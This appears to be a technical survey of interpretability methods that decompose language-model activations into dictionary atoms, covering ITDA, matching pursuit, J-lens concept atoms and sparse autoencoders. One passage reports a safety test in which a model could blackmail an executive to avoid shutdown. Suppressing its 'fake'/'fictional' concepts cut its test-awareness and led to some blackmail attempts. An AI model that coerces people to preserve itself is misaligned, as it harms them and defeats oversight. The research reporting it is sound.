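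The threshold applies to the absolute error, which grows with the square of the activation's length, so the two orders give different dictionary sizes at τ = 0.15. In either order, the atom made from the first activation leaves 3.2% of the second activation's squared length unexplained. Because (2, 1) is longer than (1.6, 1.2), the error is 0.16 when (2, 1) comes second and 0.128 when (1.6, 1.2) does, and only 0.16 exceeds the threshold.

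Real activations differ in length by much more than this. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that in the residual streams of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the activation at the first position was around 14 times as long as those at later positions in the same layer. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reported first-position spikes of 11 times in Gemma-3-12b and 310 times in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

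Suppose a typical activation has length 1 and an unusual one has length 14 (squared length 196). A reconstruction that captures 99% of the long activation's squared length still has a squared error of 1.96. The typical activation's squared error cannot exceed 1, even if no atom matches it. With τ = 1.5, ITDA would add the well-reconstructed long activation and never add a typical one.

The most extreme cases may do little harm, however. Llama and Mistral models put a fixed marker at the start of every prompt, and in the 2026 measurements the activation at that position was identical across all eight prompts. ITDA needs only one atom for it, and may well have that atom from the beginning, since the activation occurs in every prompt. The larger risk comes from models without a fixed marker, where the first token varies, and from smaller differences in activation length elsewhere in the text.

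Removing the long activations by redesigning the network also looks difficult. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a transformer with a separate protected channel for the information the model uses to produce its output. The outsized values, which sit in a few coordinates of the start token's activation, reappeared in that channel.

An easier option is to divide the error by the activation's squared length. This relative error is 0.032 for each member of the pair above. It may also better reflect what affects the model's computation, because layer normalisation rescales each token's vector before the next block processes it. The dictionary still depends on order, though. With a relative threshold of 0.1, orders A and B produce the same two different dictionaries as before.

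Shabalin and colleagues normalise the activations of FLUX.1 before building the dictionary because a few dozen directions hold most of the variance in the model's residual stream. Equalising the coordinates prevents a few of them from dominating the error, but it does not by itself give every activation the same length. The paper measures error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the mean activation.

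A more general concern is that the rule selects activations that the dictionary reconstructs poorly. An activation can be hard to reconstruct because it contains something important that the dictionary lacks, or because it comes from garbled or unusual text, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two. The published decompositions of English prompts using the Llama dictionary include atoms from Turkish, Norwegian and Portuguese text and from an XML header, although these examples don't show how much of the dictionary consists of such material.

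Training an autoencoder minimises its average error. An activation that occurs once in a million tokens has almost no influence on that average, so training is unlikely to produce an atom for it. ITDA adds an atom the first time such an activation appears, if the error is above τ. This makes ITDA better suited to covering rare cases, but leaves less room in a dictionary of limited size for atoms that would slightly improve millions of ordinary reconstructions.

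### Which pursuit algorithm builds the dictionary?

Other parts of the ITDA paper leave it unclear whether the construction uses matching pursuit or OMP. The appendix gives a full listing of matching pursuit, and the published abstract refers to a threshold on the matching pursuit reconstruction. The listing for building the dictionary calls OMP, but its title includes "Inference-Time Optimization". Shabalin and colleagues use that name for gradient pursuit, which they describe as the algorithm behind ITDA.

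With L0 = 1, matching pursuit, gradient pursuit and OMP are identical, so the worked example is unaffected. With more picks, they can differ in whether they add an activation to the dictionary. Suppose the dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), with two picks and τ = 0.05. Matching pursuit and gradient pursuit would add (2, 1) as a fourth atom, but OMP would not because it reconstructs (2, 1) exactly.

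OMP should therefore usually give a smaller dictionary for the same τ. If someone then decodes with matching pursuit, some activations that passed the test during construction will have errors above τ. Reproducing an ITDA requires knowing which algorithm was used for construction and which for decoding.

The text and the listing also differ on when atoms are scaled. In the text, ITDA adds activations already scaled to length one, but in the listing it scales them only at the end of each batch. Taken literally, the listing would compare an activation with unscaled atoms from earlier in its batch, and matching pursuit would fail badly. If the dictionary held the unscaled atom (1.6, 1.2), its dot product with (2, 1) would be 4.4, and using this as the coefficient would give (7.04, 5.28), with a squared error of about 44. OMP would find the correct coefficient of 1.1 by least squares, but would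 still tend to pick long atoms over better-aligned short ones. Scaling each atom immediately avoids both problems.

### Other ways to choose atoms from data

The simplest alternative is to pick activations at random. This fixes the dictionary's size in advance, requires no decoding during construction, and does not depend on the order of the data. Leask and colleagues describe activations by reference to stored ones, an idea they took from earlier work on relative representations. That work uses randomly chosen reference points, but they preferred a deterministic rule because they wanted to compare the dictionaries of different models.

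A random sample contains each kind of activation roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. If one picks 17,939 activations from a million, a kind that makes up 1% of the data contributes about 179 atoms, many of them perhaps nearly identical, while an activation that occurs only once has a 1.8% chance of inclusion. The threshold rule would stop adding activations of the common kind once the dictionary could reconstruct them well, and would add the rare one if its reconstruction error was too large. Experiments are needed to determine whether this gives better reconstructions than a random sample.

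Another option is to add only the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In order A with L0 = 2, decoding (1.6, 1.2) with the atom (1, 0) leaves the pursuit residual (0, 1.2), so the new atom would be (0, 1). These two atoms reconstruct all four activations exactly, whereas adding whole activations gives three atoms. However, an atom made this way is not an activation that the model computed, so its label identifies its source but doesn't describe the atom itself.

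Shabalin and colleagues tried using residuals as atoms on FLUX.1, and also tried pruning the finished dictionary with K-means clustering, which groups similar vectors together. Neither change significantly improved the trade-off between size and accuracy. The result for residuals is a little surprising, because new atoms that are perpendicular to the ones already chosen should overlap less. This may be because a residual is specific to the activation it came from, and so is less useful for reconstructing others.

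Using data points as atoms is older than language models. In 2009, John Wright and colleagues applied it to face recognition, with the training photographs as the dictionary. *A Robust Matching Pursuit Algorithm Using Information Theoretic Learning* (2020) also uses training samples, written as vectors, as atoms, but it changes the search. To rank the atoms, it finds the best coefficient for each one and scores the match with a measure of correlation meant to be more robust than the dot product with the test sample. This could be relevant to language models too, since a few very large coordinates can dominate a dot product.

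Storing every sample is practical for a modest collection of photographs but much less so for language model activations. A million activations from Llama 3.1 70B contain about 8.2 billion numbers. ITDA's threshold rule reduces the million activations to 17,939. Without it, each step of the search would have to compare the residual with about 56 times as many atoms.

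## Can class means or concept vectors serve as the dictionary?

Class means and concept vectors can serve as the dictionary, but so far they have reconstructed only a small part of each activation, except when the code used too many atoms to be sparse. Unlike ITDA's stored activations, these atoms stand for things a researcher has named in advance, such as French text or the concept of lightning. Most researchers who use them want to find or change those things and care less about complete reconstruction.

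### Making atoms without training

The simplest such atom is a class mean, the average activation over all examples with the same label. Averaging keeps what the examples have in common and cancels much of what differs between them.

A difference of means subtracts the average activation over examples without a property from the average over examples with it. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, computed one for a grammatical role by taking the mean activation for a person doing something and subtracting the mean for the same person when someone else does it to them. Such estimates can be unstable. When they refitted the direction on resampled sentences, using last-token activations, its average cosine with the original was 0.58 to 0.68, below the 0.8 they required.

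Concept vectors can also come from prompts that mention the concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "Tell me about {concept}". They recorded the activation just before the model's reply and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts.

Text embeddings can also serve as atoms in models that embed images and text in one space, such as OpenAI's CLIP. For example, the embedding of the phrase "a bird with ruffled feathers" can help decode the embedding of a photograph.

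The rows of a language model's unembedding matrix can also serve as atoms. Each row is a direction for one token in the vocabulary, and the model scores that token as a possible next token by taking the dot product of the row with its last activation. These rows fit the last layer much better than earlier ones.

### Why class means need centring

Suppose two classes have the means (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, because they share a large first coordinate. The classes differ only in the second coordinate, which makes up about 1% of each mean's squared length.

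Centring subtracts the overall mean, here (10, 0), from every class mean. This leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

This difference affects matching pursuit. Take the activation (11, −0.5), which belongs to the second class. With the original means scaled to length one, its dot products are 10.90 and 11.00. The search picks the right atom, but the margin is only 1%, so a small disturbance could reverse the choice. After centring, the activation becomes (1, −0.5) and its dot products are −0.5 and 0.5. A non-negative search clearly picks the second class, but a search that ranks by absolute value has a tie because the two centred atoms point in opposite directions.

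The activation has to be centred too. Otherwise, the centred atoms would reconstruct (10, −1) as (0, −1), with a squared error of 100. The usual procedure is to subtract the mean, decode, and add the mean back. This gives every reconstruction an extra atom that isn't counted towards its sparsity, with a coefficient fixed at 1. The decoder bias b_dec has the same role in a sparse autoencoder.

The shared part can be large in text embeddings. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) compared the embeddings of all 1,000 class names in the image dataset ImageNet. Over all 499,500 pairs, the mean cosine was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10. The highest was 1.00, probably because a few classes have the same name, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine.

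For a large set of unit vectors, the average pairwise cosine nearly equals the squared length of their mean. Subtracting the mean would therefore remove about 59% of the average squared length of these embeddings and leave vectors whose dot products average slightly below zero.

### The span limit

Pursuit adds up multiples of atoms, so every reconstruction lies in the span of the dictionary, the set of all points that such sums can reach. A dictionary with fewer atoms than the activation has dimensions cannot span the whole space. For any code, whatever its L0,

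‖x − x̂‖² ≥ ‖x − Px‖²

where Px is the projection of x onto the span, the closest point in it.

For example, let the atoms be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let x be (2, 1, 2). The closest point they can reconstruct is (2, 1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 4, or 44% of the squared length of x. OMP reaches this point in two picks, after which neither atom can reduce the error further. A non-negative search can do worse because it cannot give an atom a negative coefficient. It would reconstruct (−2, 1, 2) as (0, 1, 0), with a squared error of 8 instead of 4.

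There are usually far too few class means to span the activation space. Centred means add up to zero, so 100 of them span at most 99 dimensions. A randomly oriented vector projected into that span would keep on average 13% of its squared length in the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, and 1.2% in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 8,192. The share could be a lot higher for real activations, because they vary much more in some directions than in others and class means may well point along the important ones. But anything that does not vary between the chosen classes is lost, even at the highest L0. The ITDA dictionary for the same Llama model probably avoids this limit, because it has more than twice as many atoms as dimensions.

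### One atom per vocabulary token: the J-lens

A vocabulary gives a dictionary large enough to span the space, and Gurnee and colleagues found a way to make its directions useful before the last layer, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the derivatives measure how a small change to each coordinate of an activation changes each coordinate of the model's final activations. The computation for one layer has four steps.

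1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts that resemble its original training text.
2. For each token, measure by backpropagation how a small change to its activation at this layer would change the last layer's activations, for that token and all later ones.
3. Average the resulting tables over tokens and prompts. This gives one matrix J, with d rows and d columns.
4. Multiply the unembedding matrix by J. Each row of the product is the atom for one vocabulary token.

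The atom for token w is v_w = u_w J, where u_w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The method uses backpropagation only to measure the model, with no gradient descent.

To see why J matters, suppose u_w is (1, 0) and the layers in between move the second coordinate into the first and double it. The atom for w at the earlier layer is then (0, 2). The logit lens, an older method, would use (1, 0) at every layer, which is the wrong direction at the earlier layer. The two methods agree closely in the last several layers.

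The averaging separates a general tendency to make the model say a word from the activation's effects in one particular text. Including later tokens lets an atom represent a word the model may say eventually, not just the next one.

Gurnee and colleagues decode activations using gradient pursuit with non-negative coefficients and usually at most 25 atoms. They call the set of points these codes can represent the J-space. It is not a linear subspace, because the sum of two 25-atom codes may need 50 atoms.

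### How much the J-space rebuilds

Because any large dictionary can partly fit an activation, the researchers compared the J-lens atoms with the same number of random directions. They counted how many atoms the search could add before the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. The median count was around 25 in the middle layers and close to zero in roughly the first third of the model.

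| What they decoded | Atoms | Share of variance rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in the middle layers | about 25 | at most 10% more than random directions |
| Concept vectors from "Tell me about" prompts | 16 | 6–7% (median) |
| Centred means for concepts the prompt only implies | 25 | about 10–15% |

These figures are low because the decomposition can use only a few atoms, all with positive coefficients. The span limit does not explain them, since the vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, and in the middle layers the J-lens atoms spread over most of the space.

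The J-space therefore reconstructs activations poorly, but Gurnee and colleagues argue that it contains the part of them that the model uses for reporting and multi-step reasoning.

### What the J-space atoms can change

Most of their tests swap one concept for another inside an activation. They fit the activation with the two concepts' atoms by least squares, swap the two coefficients, and leave everything perpendicular to both atoms unchanged.

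One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The atom for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Swapping it for the atom for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the answer matching the swapped-in concept ranked first 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

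A more direct test of the decomposition split each concept vector into the part that 16 atoms could rebuild and the remainder. The task was to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers used each part, scaled to the same size, to swap one item for another. The small rebuilt part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the pure J-lens atoms.

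They repeated the test on 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider. The rebuilt part changed the answer in 61% of trials, about as often as the raw atoms. The remainder changed it in 28%, but only 6% when they held the relevant J-space coefficients at their original values. The remainder had apparently worked mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

These results partly follow from how J-lens atoms are defined. They are the directions that most affect the model's output, so pushing along them should change its answers more than pushing along other directions. Scaling the parts to the same size does not remove this advantage, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the next MLP block responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens atoms as to random directions. However, they tried the remainder at several times the strength in a related experiment,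 in which the model had to report a concept injected into its activations, and it still produced few reports.

Two other findings are harder to explain if the atoms simply push the model toward a particular output. Swapping the atom for "spider" took effect earlier than swapping the answer, "8", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" atom worked by containing a bit of the answer, both swaps would take effect at the same depth. The effect also depended on the task. With a Spanish passage, exchanging the atoms for "Spanish" and "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but had almost no effect on its ability to continue the passage in Spanish or notice a French sentence inserted into it.

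In a test with sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. The failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present, which may mean that the model computes with small numbers elsewhere or that the atoms for small numbers point in the wrong direction.

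Removing the ten most active atoms for each token, over a band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero in the strongest version of the experiment. Atoms for words the model was about to output were left in place. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but it dropped more on translation and summarisation.

Because every atom has a name, a researcher can also choose which concepts to remove. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, atoms such as "fake" and "fictional" were active early in the prompt. Removing these and related atoms reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test from 71% to 3%. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

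### What a sum of named concepts leaves out

A sum has no order, so a code with one atom each for "doctor", "treat" and "lawyer" doesn't distinguish the doctor treating the lawyer from the lawyer treating the doctor, unless it has an additional atom or its coefficients differ consistently between the two cases.

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether J-space codes contain any such difference, using Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. For each model, they built 2,400 sentences in which the same people swap roles, with active and passive versions so that word order would not reveal the roles. They decoded each activation by pursuit with at most 16 atoms, refitting the coefficients by non-negative least squares after every pick. A linear classifier then predicted from all or part of each activation whether a person was doing the action or receiving it.

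| What the classifier read, at the last token | Accuracy over the three models |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.975–0.989 |
| Remainder after subtracting the J-space part | 0.949–0.984 |
| Projection onto 16 random dimensions | 0.589–0.643 |
| J-space part | 0.573–0.587 |

Chance is 0.5, so the J-space part contained very little information about roles, less than a random slice of the activation of the same size. The pursuit had left nearly all of that information in the remainder. More flexible classifiers did not change the ranking. The most active atoms included words such as "noun", "pronoun" and "Passive", so the codes described the sentence's grammar but did not make clear who did what.

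The near-perfect scores for the full activation come from tests on the same pairs of people the classifier was trained on. On new pairs, every source scored below chance at the last token, which the researchers attributed to the set-up. At the token for the person, the full activation scored 0.59 to 0.64 on new pairs and the J-space part scored 0.51 to 0.52, so the full activation still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

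Removing the ten strongest atoms caused clear damage specific to roles in only one of the three models. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, removing them at the person's token lowered accuracy on roles from 0.990 to 0.740. Accuracy on a control question about professions held up, and removing random directions did almost nothing. In at least this model, then, the atoms carry something the task needs, even though the classifier could not read the role from them. The researchers also tried to change the roles by steering, but the results are largely inconclusive. They could not separate the effect from that of control directions, and a check on their editing method failed in all three models.

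Dawlah and colleagues write that the J-space accounts for 6–7% of activation variance. Gurnee and colleagues report that figure for concept vectors, and for activations they report that the J-space accounts for up to 10% more variance than random directions do.

I expect order to be less of a problem for stored activations, since an atom recorded at "lawyer" in a particular sentence can include the lawyer's role there. Running the same experiment on an ITDA would show whether a sparse code keeps this information.

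A vocabulary also lacks atoms for phrases such as "black hole", and averaging the atoms for "black" and "hole" would give "hole black" the same vector. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, compute a vector for the whole phrase instead. They insert the phrase into a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by a statement that the capital of France is Paris. They record the activations on that last sentence, subtract the average at each position, and pool the results.

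They checked the vectors on 500 ordinary words, splitting each in two so that "airport" became "air" and "port". The vector built from the pieces was closest to the original word's J-lens atom in at least 98% of cases in all five models. Using the first piece alone or the mean of both succeeded in at most 67% of cases.

Their method, Concept Lens, does not use pursuit. It ranks each candidate by its own agreement with the activation, so several near-synonyms can all score well for the same reason. Its accuracy also depends heavily on having the right candidate in the list. On 2,400 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of them on average using the J-lens, and for 54.5% using a variant called the R-lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending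 on the model and the lens. A dictionary of named concepts has the same weakness, because pursuit can only return concepts that are already in the dictionary.

### Text embeddings as atoms for images

Two methods from 2024, SpLiCE for CLIP and PaCE for language models, already represented a model's internal vectors as sparse sums of concept vectors. More recent work on images uses OMP for the decoding.

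*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) builds a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that must predict from scores for concepts people can understand. Each atom in its dictionary is the CLIP text embedding of a short description, such as "orange legs and feet". OMP writes an image's embedding as a weighted sum of these atoms, the method discards the remainder, and a linear layer predicts the class from the sum.

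Much of this requires training. The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on the image embeddings to find candidate concepts. One AI model describes the images that most activate each autoencoder direction, and a second turns the descriptions into concepts and rates their usefulness. The final linear layer is also trained. Only the decoding and the last selection of atoms work without gradient descent.

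That selection is a greedy search over the dictionary. Each step adds the concept that most reduces the total reconstruction error over a sample of training images, and drops any candidate that is a linear combination of concepts already chosen. On average over three datasets, this gave better accuracy than random selection or K-means, especially for small dictionaries. A single odd image has little influence because the search judges each concept by how much it helps the whole sample, whereas ITDA's rule depends on how badly the dictionary reconstructs one activation. However, the search needs all the images and candidates at the start.

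On 11 image datasets, the classifier reached an average accuracy of 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features and 85.72% for LaBo, an earlier concept bottleneck model. But the codes are barely sparse. For each image, the method searches for the best number of atoms between 650 and the size of the whole pool. The selected concepts are linearly independent and the embeddings have 768 dimensions, so the dictionary can have at most 768 atoms, and 650 is about 85% of that maximum.

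With so many atoms, the reconstruction should be almost the same as the original embedding, so a linear layer should perform about as well on either. Without any labelled training images, CLIP classified 69.69% of images correctly from the original embeddings and 69.73% from the reconstructions, which fits this explanation. If so, high accuracy is weak evidence that a few named concepts explain the prediction. The example explanations list the three concepts that contribute most, out of at least 650.

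A test with smaller dictionaries is more informative, because a code cannot use more atoms than the dictionary contains. On the same three datasets, accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and had almost stopped improving at 300.

Part of the difficulty may come from using text atoms to reconstruct image embeddings. Bilgiç and colleagues cite earlier research showing that CLIP places text and image embeddings in separate regions. A code made of text atoms has to represent the constant offset between them as well as the content of the image, unless the method centres both kinds of embedding first.

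Bilgiç and colleagues use OMP for the opposite purpose, keeping the pursuit residual instead of the code. They work with heatmaps that are meant to show which part of an image matches a word, but that often highlight a dog when the word is "cat" because the two text embeddings share a large component. If "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.6, 0.8), then for any method that depends linearly on the text embedding, the heatmap for "cat" contains 0.6 times the heatmap for "dog".

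Their remedy is to decode the embedding of "cat" with a dictionary of concepts that might be confused with it. In the example, OMP picks "dog" with a coefficient of 0.6 and leaves the residual (0, 0.8), which they rescale to (0, 1) and use as the new query. The residual has no component along "dog" because OMP makes it perpendicular to every atom it has picked. The span limit is useful here because they want the part of the embedding that the dictionary cannot represent.

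For each target word, a language model suggested the 40 atoms in the main dictionary: 15 things that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same scene, and 10 broader or narrower terms. The method drops atoms too similar to the target, since otherwise it could delete the target's own meaning.

The team tested nine combinations of heatmap method and model, and scored how well the heatmaps separated objects in the picture from absent ones. The average area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, rose from 70.65 to 75.52, with individual gains of 0.31 to 15.05 points. Using ordinary ImageNet class names as the dictionary still raised the score by 3.44 points. However, the method did not always weaken the heatmaps for absent objects. Their mean average precision rose in seven of the nine combinations, though by less than it did for objects that were present.

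### Compared with a trained dictionary

There seems to be no published test that compares class means decoded with pursuit to a trained autoencoder on language-model activations. Such a test would need to use dictionaries of equal size, match L0, and centre the activations for both methods. It should also report the error after projecting the activations onto the span of the class means, to show how much of the pursuit's error comes from the atoms and how much from the search.

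The closest evidence is a comparison by Gurnee and colleagues of sparse autoencoder atoms with J-lens directions. Only a small fraction of the autoencoder atoms aligned with the J-space. The others were mostly low-level features that track syntax and bookkeeping, which a dictionary of words or topics would probably miss. Even within the J-space, the trained atoms may have an advantage. In the early part of the middle layers, the next MLP block responded more strongly to the best-aligned autoencoder atoms than to the J-lens atoms. The researchers take this as a sign that the autoencoder comes closer to the directions the model uses, because the J-lens is limited to single tokens.

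## How does reconstruction compare with a trained autoencoder's?

ITDA reconstructs activations roughly as well as the original kind of sparse autoencoder on small language models, but worse than newer autoencoders. It does much worse on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model in the comparison. The stored activations seem to limit reconstruction more than matching pursuit does, because a search usually finds better codes than an encoder when both use the same trained atoms.

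### ITDA against trained autoencoders

Leask and colleagues took residual stream activations from Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used texts of at most 128 tokens from the Pile, a large public training dataset for language models. They cropped the ITDA dictionaries to fixed sizes and compared their CE loss scores with those of trained autoencoders of several designs.

On the Pythia models, ITDA mostly did better than ReLU autoencoders and worse than TopK ones. On Gemma 2 2B, it was substantially worse than the available pretrained autoencoders. The paper plots these scores and describes the differences in words. The statement that ITDAs "generally incur a performance penalty" appears in the preprint's abstract but not in the abstract in the conference proceedings.

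An autoencoder can have a high CE loss score and still make the model's predictions noticeably worse. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes an autoencoder for GPT-2 XL that recovered about 97.5% of the loss but raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06. The DeepMind researchers do not consider the measure very useful for deep models or for autoencoders on the residual stream, where Leask and colleagues ran their test.

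ITDA also used much less data than the autoencoders, 1.2 million tokens against hundreds of millions. However, Leask and colleagues write that this was enough for ITDA to reach its maximum performance. If so, more data would not have closed the gap. This is plausible for a dictionary of fixed size, because extra data can change which activations it contains but not how many.

They suggest building a much larger ITDA dictionary instead, since construction takes little compute. That would probably improve the reconstructions, but a comparison at equal L0 would then favour ITDA, because each atom in the code would carry more information. Naming one atom out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, while naming one out of 1,048,576 takes 20, so a 40-atom code would use 800 bits instead of 560 to identify its atoms.

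Two other differences affect the comparison in opposite directions. Unlike the autoencoders, ITDA can use negative coefficients, which gives it more possible codes at the same L0. The autoencoders have a decoder bias that doesn't count towards L0, while ITDA has to use some of its atoms to represent whatever component the activations share.

The poor result on Gemma 2 2B might be due to the size of its activations. They have 2,304 numbers, compared with 512 in Pythia-70m and 768 in Pythia-160m, so a dictionary of a given size has a larger space to cover. The pretrained Gemma autoencoders may also be a stronger baseline. With only one model of this size, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

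### Pursuit on trained dictionaries

An ITDA and an autoencoder differ in their atoms and in how they compute codes. To find out which difference causes the gap, one can keep a trained autoencoder's atoms and replace only its encoder with a search.

In the DeepMind update, Lewis Smith trained autoencoders with different sparsity penalties on the neurons of a one-layer language model, discarded the encoders, and decoded with non-negative gradient pursuit at a range of L0 values. Pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the model's loss than the original encoders did at the same L0. He saw similar results at other points in the network and in larger models.

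The best dictionary came from an autoencoder that used about 99 atoms per activation. Even when pursuit could use far fewer atoms, this dictionary beat those from autoencoders trained to be that sparse. A simpler test, which used the encoder but kept only its largest coefficients, supported this. At 20 atoms, the dictionary trained with roughly 100 did better than an autoencoder trained to use 20.

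Smith's result suggests that ITDA, too, might do better with one L0 for building the dictionary and a smaller one for decoding.

Some of pursuit's advantage in this test came from weaknesses specific to these encoders. The sparsity penalty shrinks their coefficients, and Smith notes that they often produce many tiny coefficients that contribute little to the reconstruction but count towards L0. Gradient pursuit tends to give each atom it picks a substantial coefficient. A TopK encoder has no penalty to shrink its coefficients and uses a fixed number of atoms, so replacing it with pursuit should help less.

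If matching pursuit finds better codes than a trained encoder does, then using stored activations as atoms lowers the score by more than the gap between ITDA and a trained autoencoder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autoencoder scores 0.97, its atoms decoded by pursuit score 0.98, and an ITDA of the same size scores 0.94. The gap is 0.03, but replacing the trained atoms with stored activations lowers the score by 0.04, and pursuit's better codes offset 0.01 of that loss.

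This reasoning combines results from different models and kinds of autoencoder. It also assumes that plain matching pursuit does about as well as gradient pursuit, which can adjust earlier coefficients. A direct test would use ITDA's search to decode the TopK dictionaries from the ITDA comparison.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the loss from using a shared encoder instead of finding the best code for each activation separately. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this gap cannot be zero for a standard encoder in a broad class of problems where perfect recovery is possible.

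O'Neill and colleagues' theorem concerns N features, of which at most K are present at once, with K at least 2. A linear map compresses them into an activation with M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but large enough for a search to recover the features. The encoder applies another linear map and then a nonlinear function. The inputs to the nonlinear function vary in at most M dimensions, however many outputs the encoder has, and O'Neill and colleagues show that the function cannot restore what the compression removed.

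A simple version of the problem uses the three atoms from the earlier example, d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0.8, 0.6) and d3 = (0, 1), and only activations that are positive multiples of a single atom. Matching pursuit recovers each of these activations exactly in one pick.

An encoder has to compute the coefficient of d2 from the dot product of the activation with some vector w, plus a bias. If w is d2, the activations d2 and 1.25·d1 both give a dot product of 1, so the encoder gives them the same coefficient of d2. The correct coefficient is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second.

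Changing w does not help. Because d2 = 0.8·d1 + 0.6·d3, any w with a positive dot product with d2 also has a positive dot product with d1 or d3, so some multiple of that atom has the same dot product with w as d2 does. The same is true when the dot product with d2 is negative. If it is zero, every multiple of d2 has a dot product of zero with w.

A TopK encoder avoids this failure because it compares the atoms with one another. For 1.25·d1, d1 scores 1.25 and d2 scores 1, so with k = 1 it picks d1. But when an activation contains two atoms, overlap can still cause errors, as in the earlier double-counting example.

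Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a related result for features that are either on or off, with random noise added to the activation. If a feature's atom overlaps with at least one other atom without being parallel to it, no one-layer encoder can compute the exact probability that the feature is present, whatever its weights, bias and function. That probability depends on how much of the activation the other feature explains. Matching pursuit partly accounts for this through its subtraction step.

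These theorems show that the gap exists but not how large it is. O'Neill and colleagues first measured it on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. They gave each method the true dictionary and measured the correlation between the true and recovered coefficients. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than a standard one. Starting with the standard encoder's code and improving it by gradient descent for each input scored highest. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time.

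They also trained three kinds of encoder, each with its own dictionary of 16,896 atoms, on GPT-2 small's activations for 406 million tokens. The error in the table below is a normalised squared error.

| Encoder | Error | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, as in a standard autoencoder | 0.061 | 35.7 |
| One hidden layer added | 0.055 | 31.1 |
| Iterative search, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 |

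The extra layer reduced the error by about 10% while using fewer atoms. The iterative search had the highest error but used only about half as many atoms as the standard encoder, so the results don't show which would be better at equal L0. O'Neill and colleagues also say they had not optimised their search for experiments of this size. They did not test matching pursuit or TopK autoencoders, and they think matching pursuit might have given better results for a search on trained atoms.

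### When a better search does not help

A search can only use the atoms in its dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training autoencoders on artificial activations made from a known dictionary. Each activation had 768 dimensions and contained 60 atoms on average, with positive coefficients. The true atoms were random directions, and the researchers varied their number from 3,072 to 12,288.

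They then kept each trained dictionary fixed and recomputed the codes with FISTA, an iterative method that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The table shows the results when every true atom was equally likely to appear. The match column gives the average cosine similarity between paired learned and true atoms.

| Autoencoder | True atoms | Match | Variance explained, encoder | Variance explained, FISTA |
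|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.633 | 0.872 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.434 | 0.585 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.400 | 0.423 |

When the dictionary was almost correct, the search removed about two thirds of the ReLU autoencoder's unexplained variance and a little over half of the TopK autoencoder's. The correlation between recovered and true coefficients rose from 0.833 to 0.975 for ReLU, and from 0.862 to 0.947 for TopK. The search barely helped when the dictionary was poor. With 12,288 atoms, the TopK correlation was 0.023 both before and after the search.

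The TopK comparisons are cleaner because both methods used exactly 60 atoms. With the 9,216-atom ReLU autoencoder, FISTA used 93 atoms on average and the encoder used 63, so some of the improvement may come from using more atoms. With the 12,288-atom autoencoder, FISTA used fewer atoms than the encoder, which may be why it explained slightly less variance.

These results also show that the recovery guarantees discussed earlier are cautious. By Tropp's lower limit on coherence, no dictionary of 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions can have a guarantee for more than 16 atoms at a time, but the search recovered the coefficients almost perfectly from activations containing about 60. This may not carry over to ITDA, because stored activations overlap much more than random directions do.

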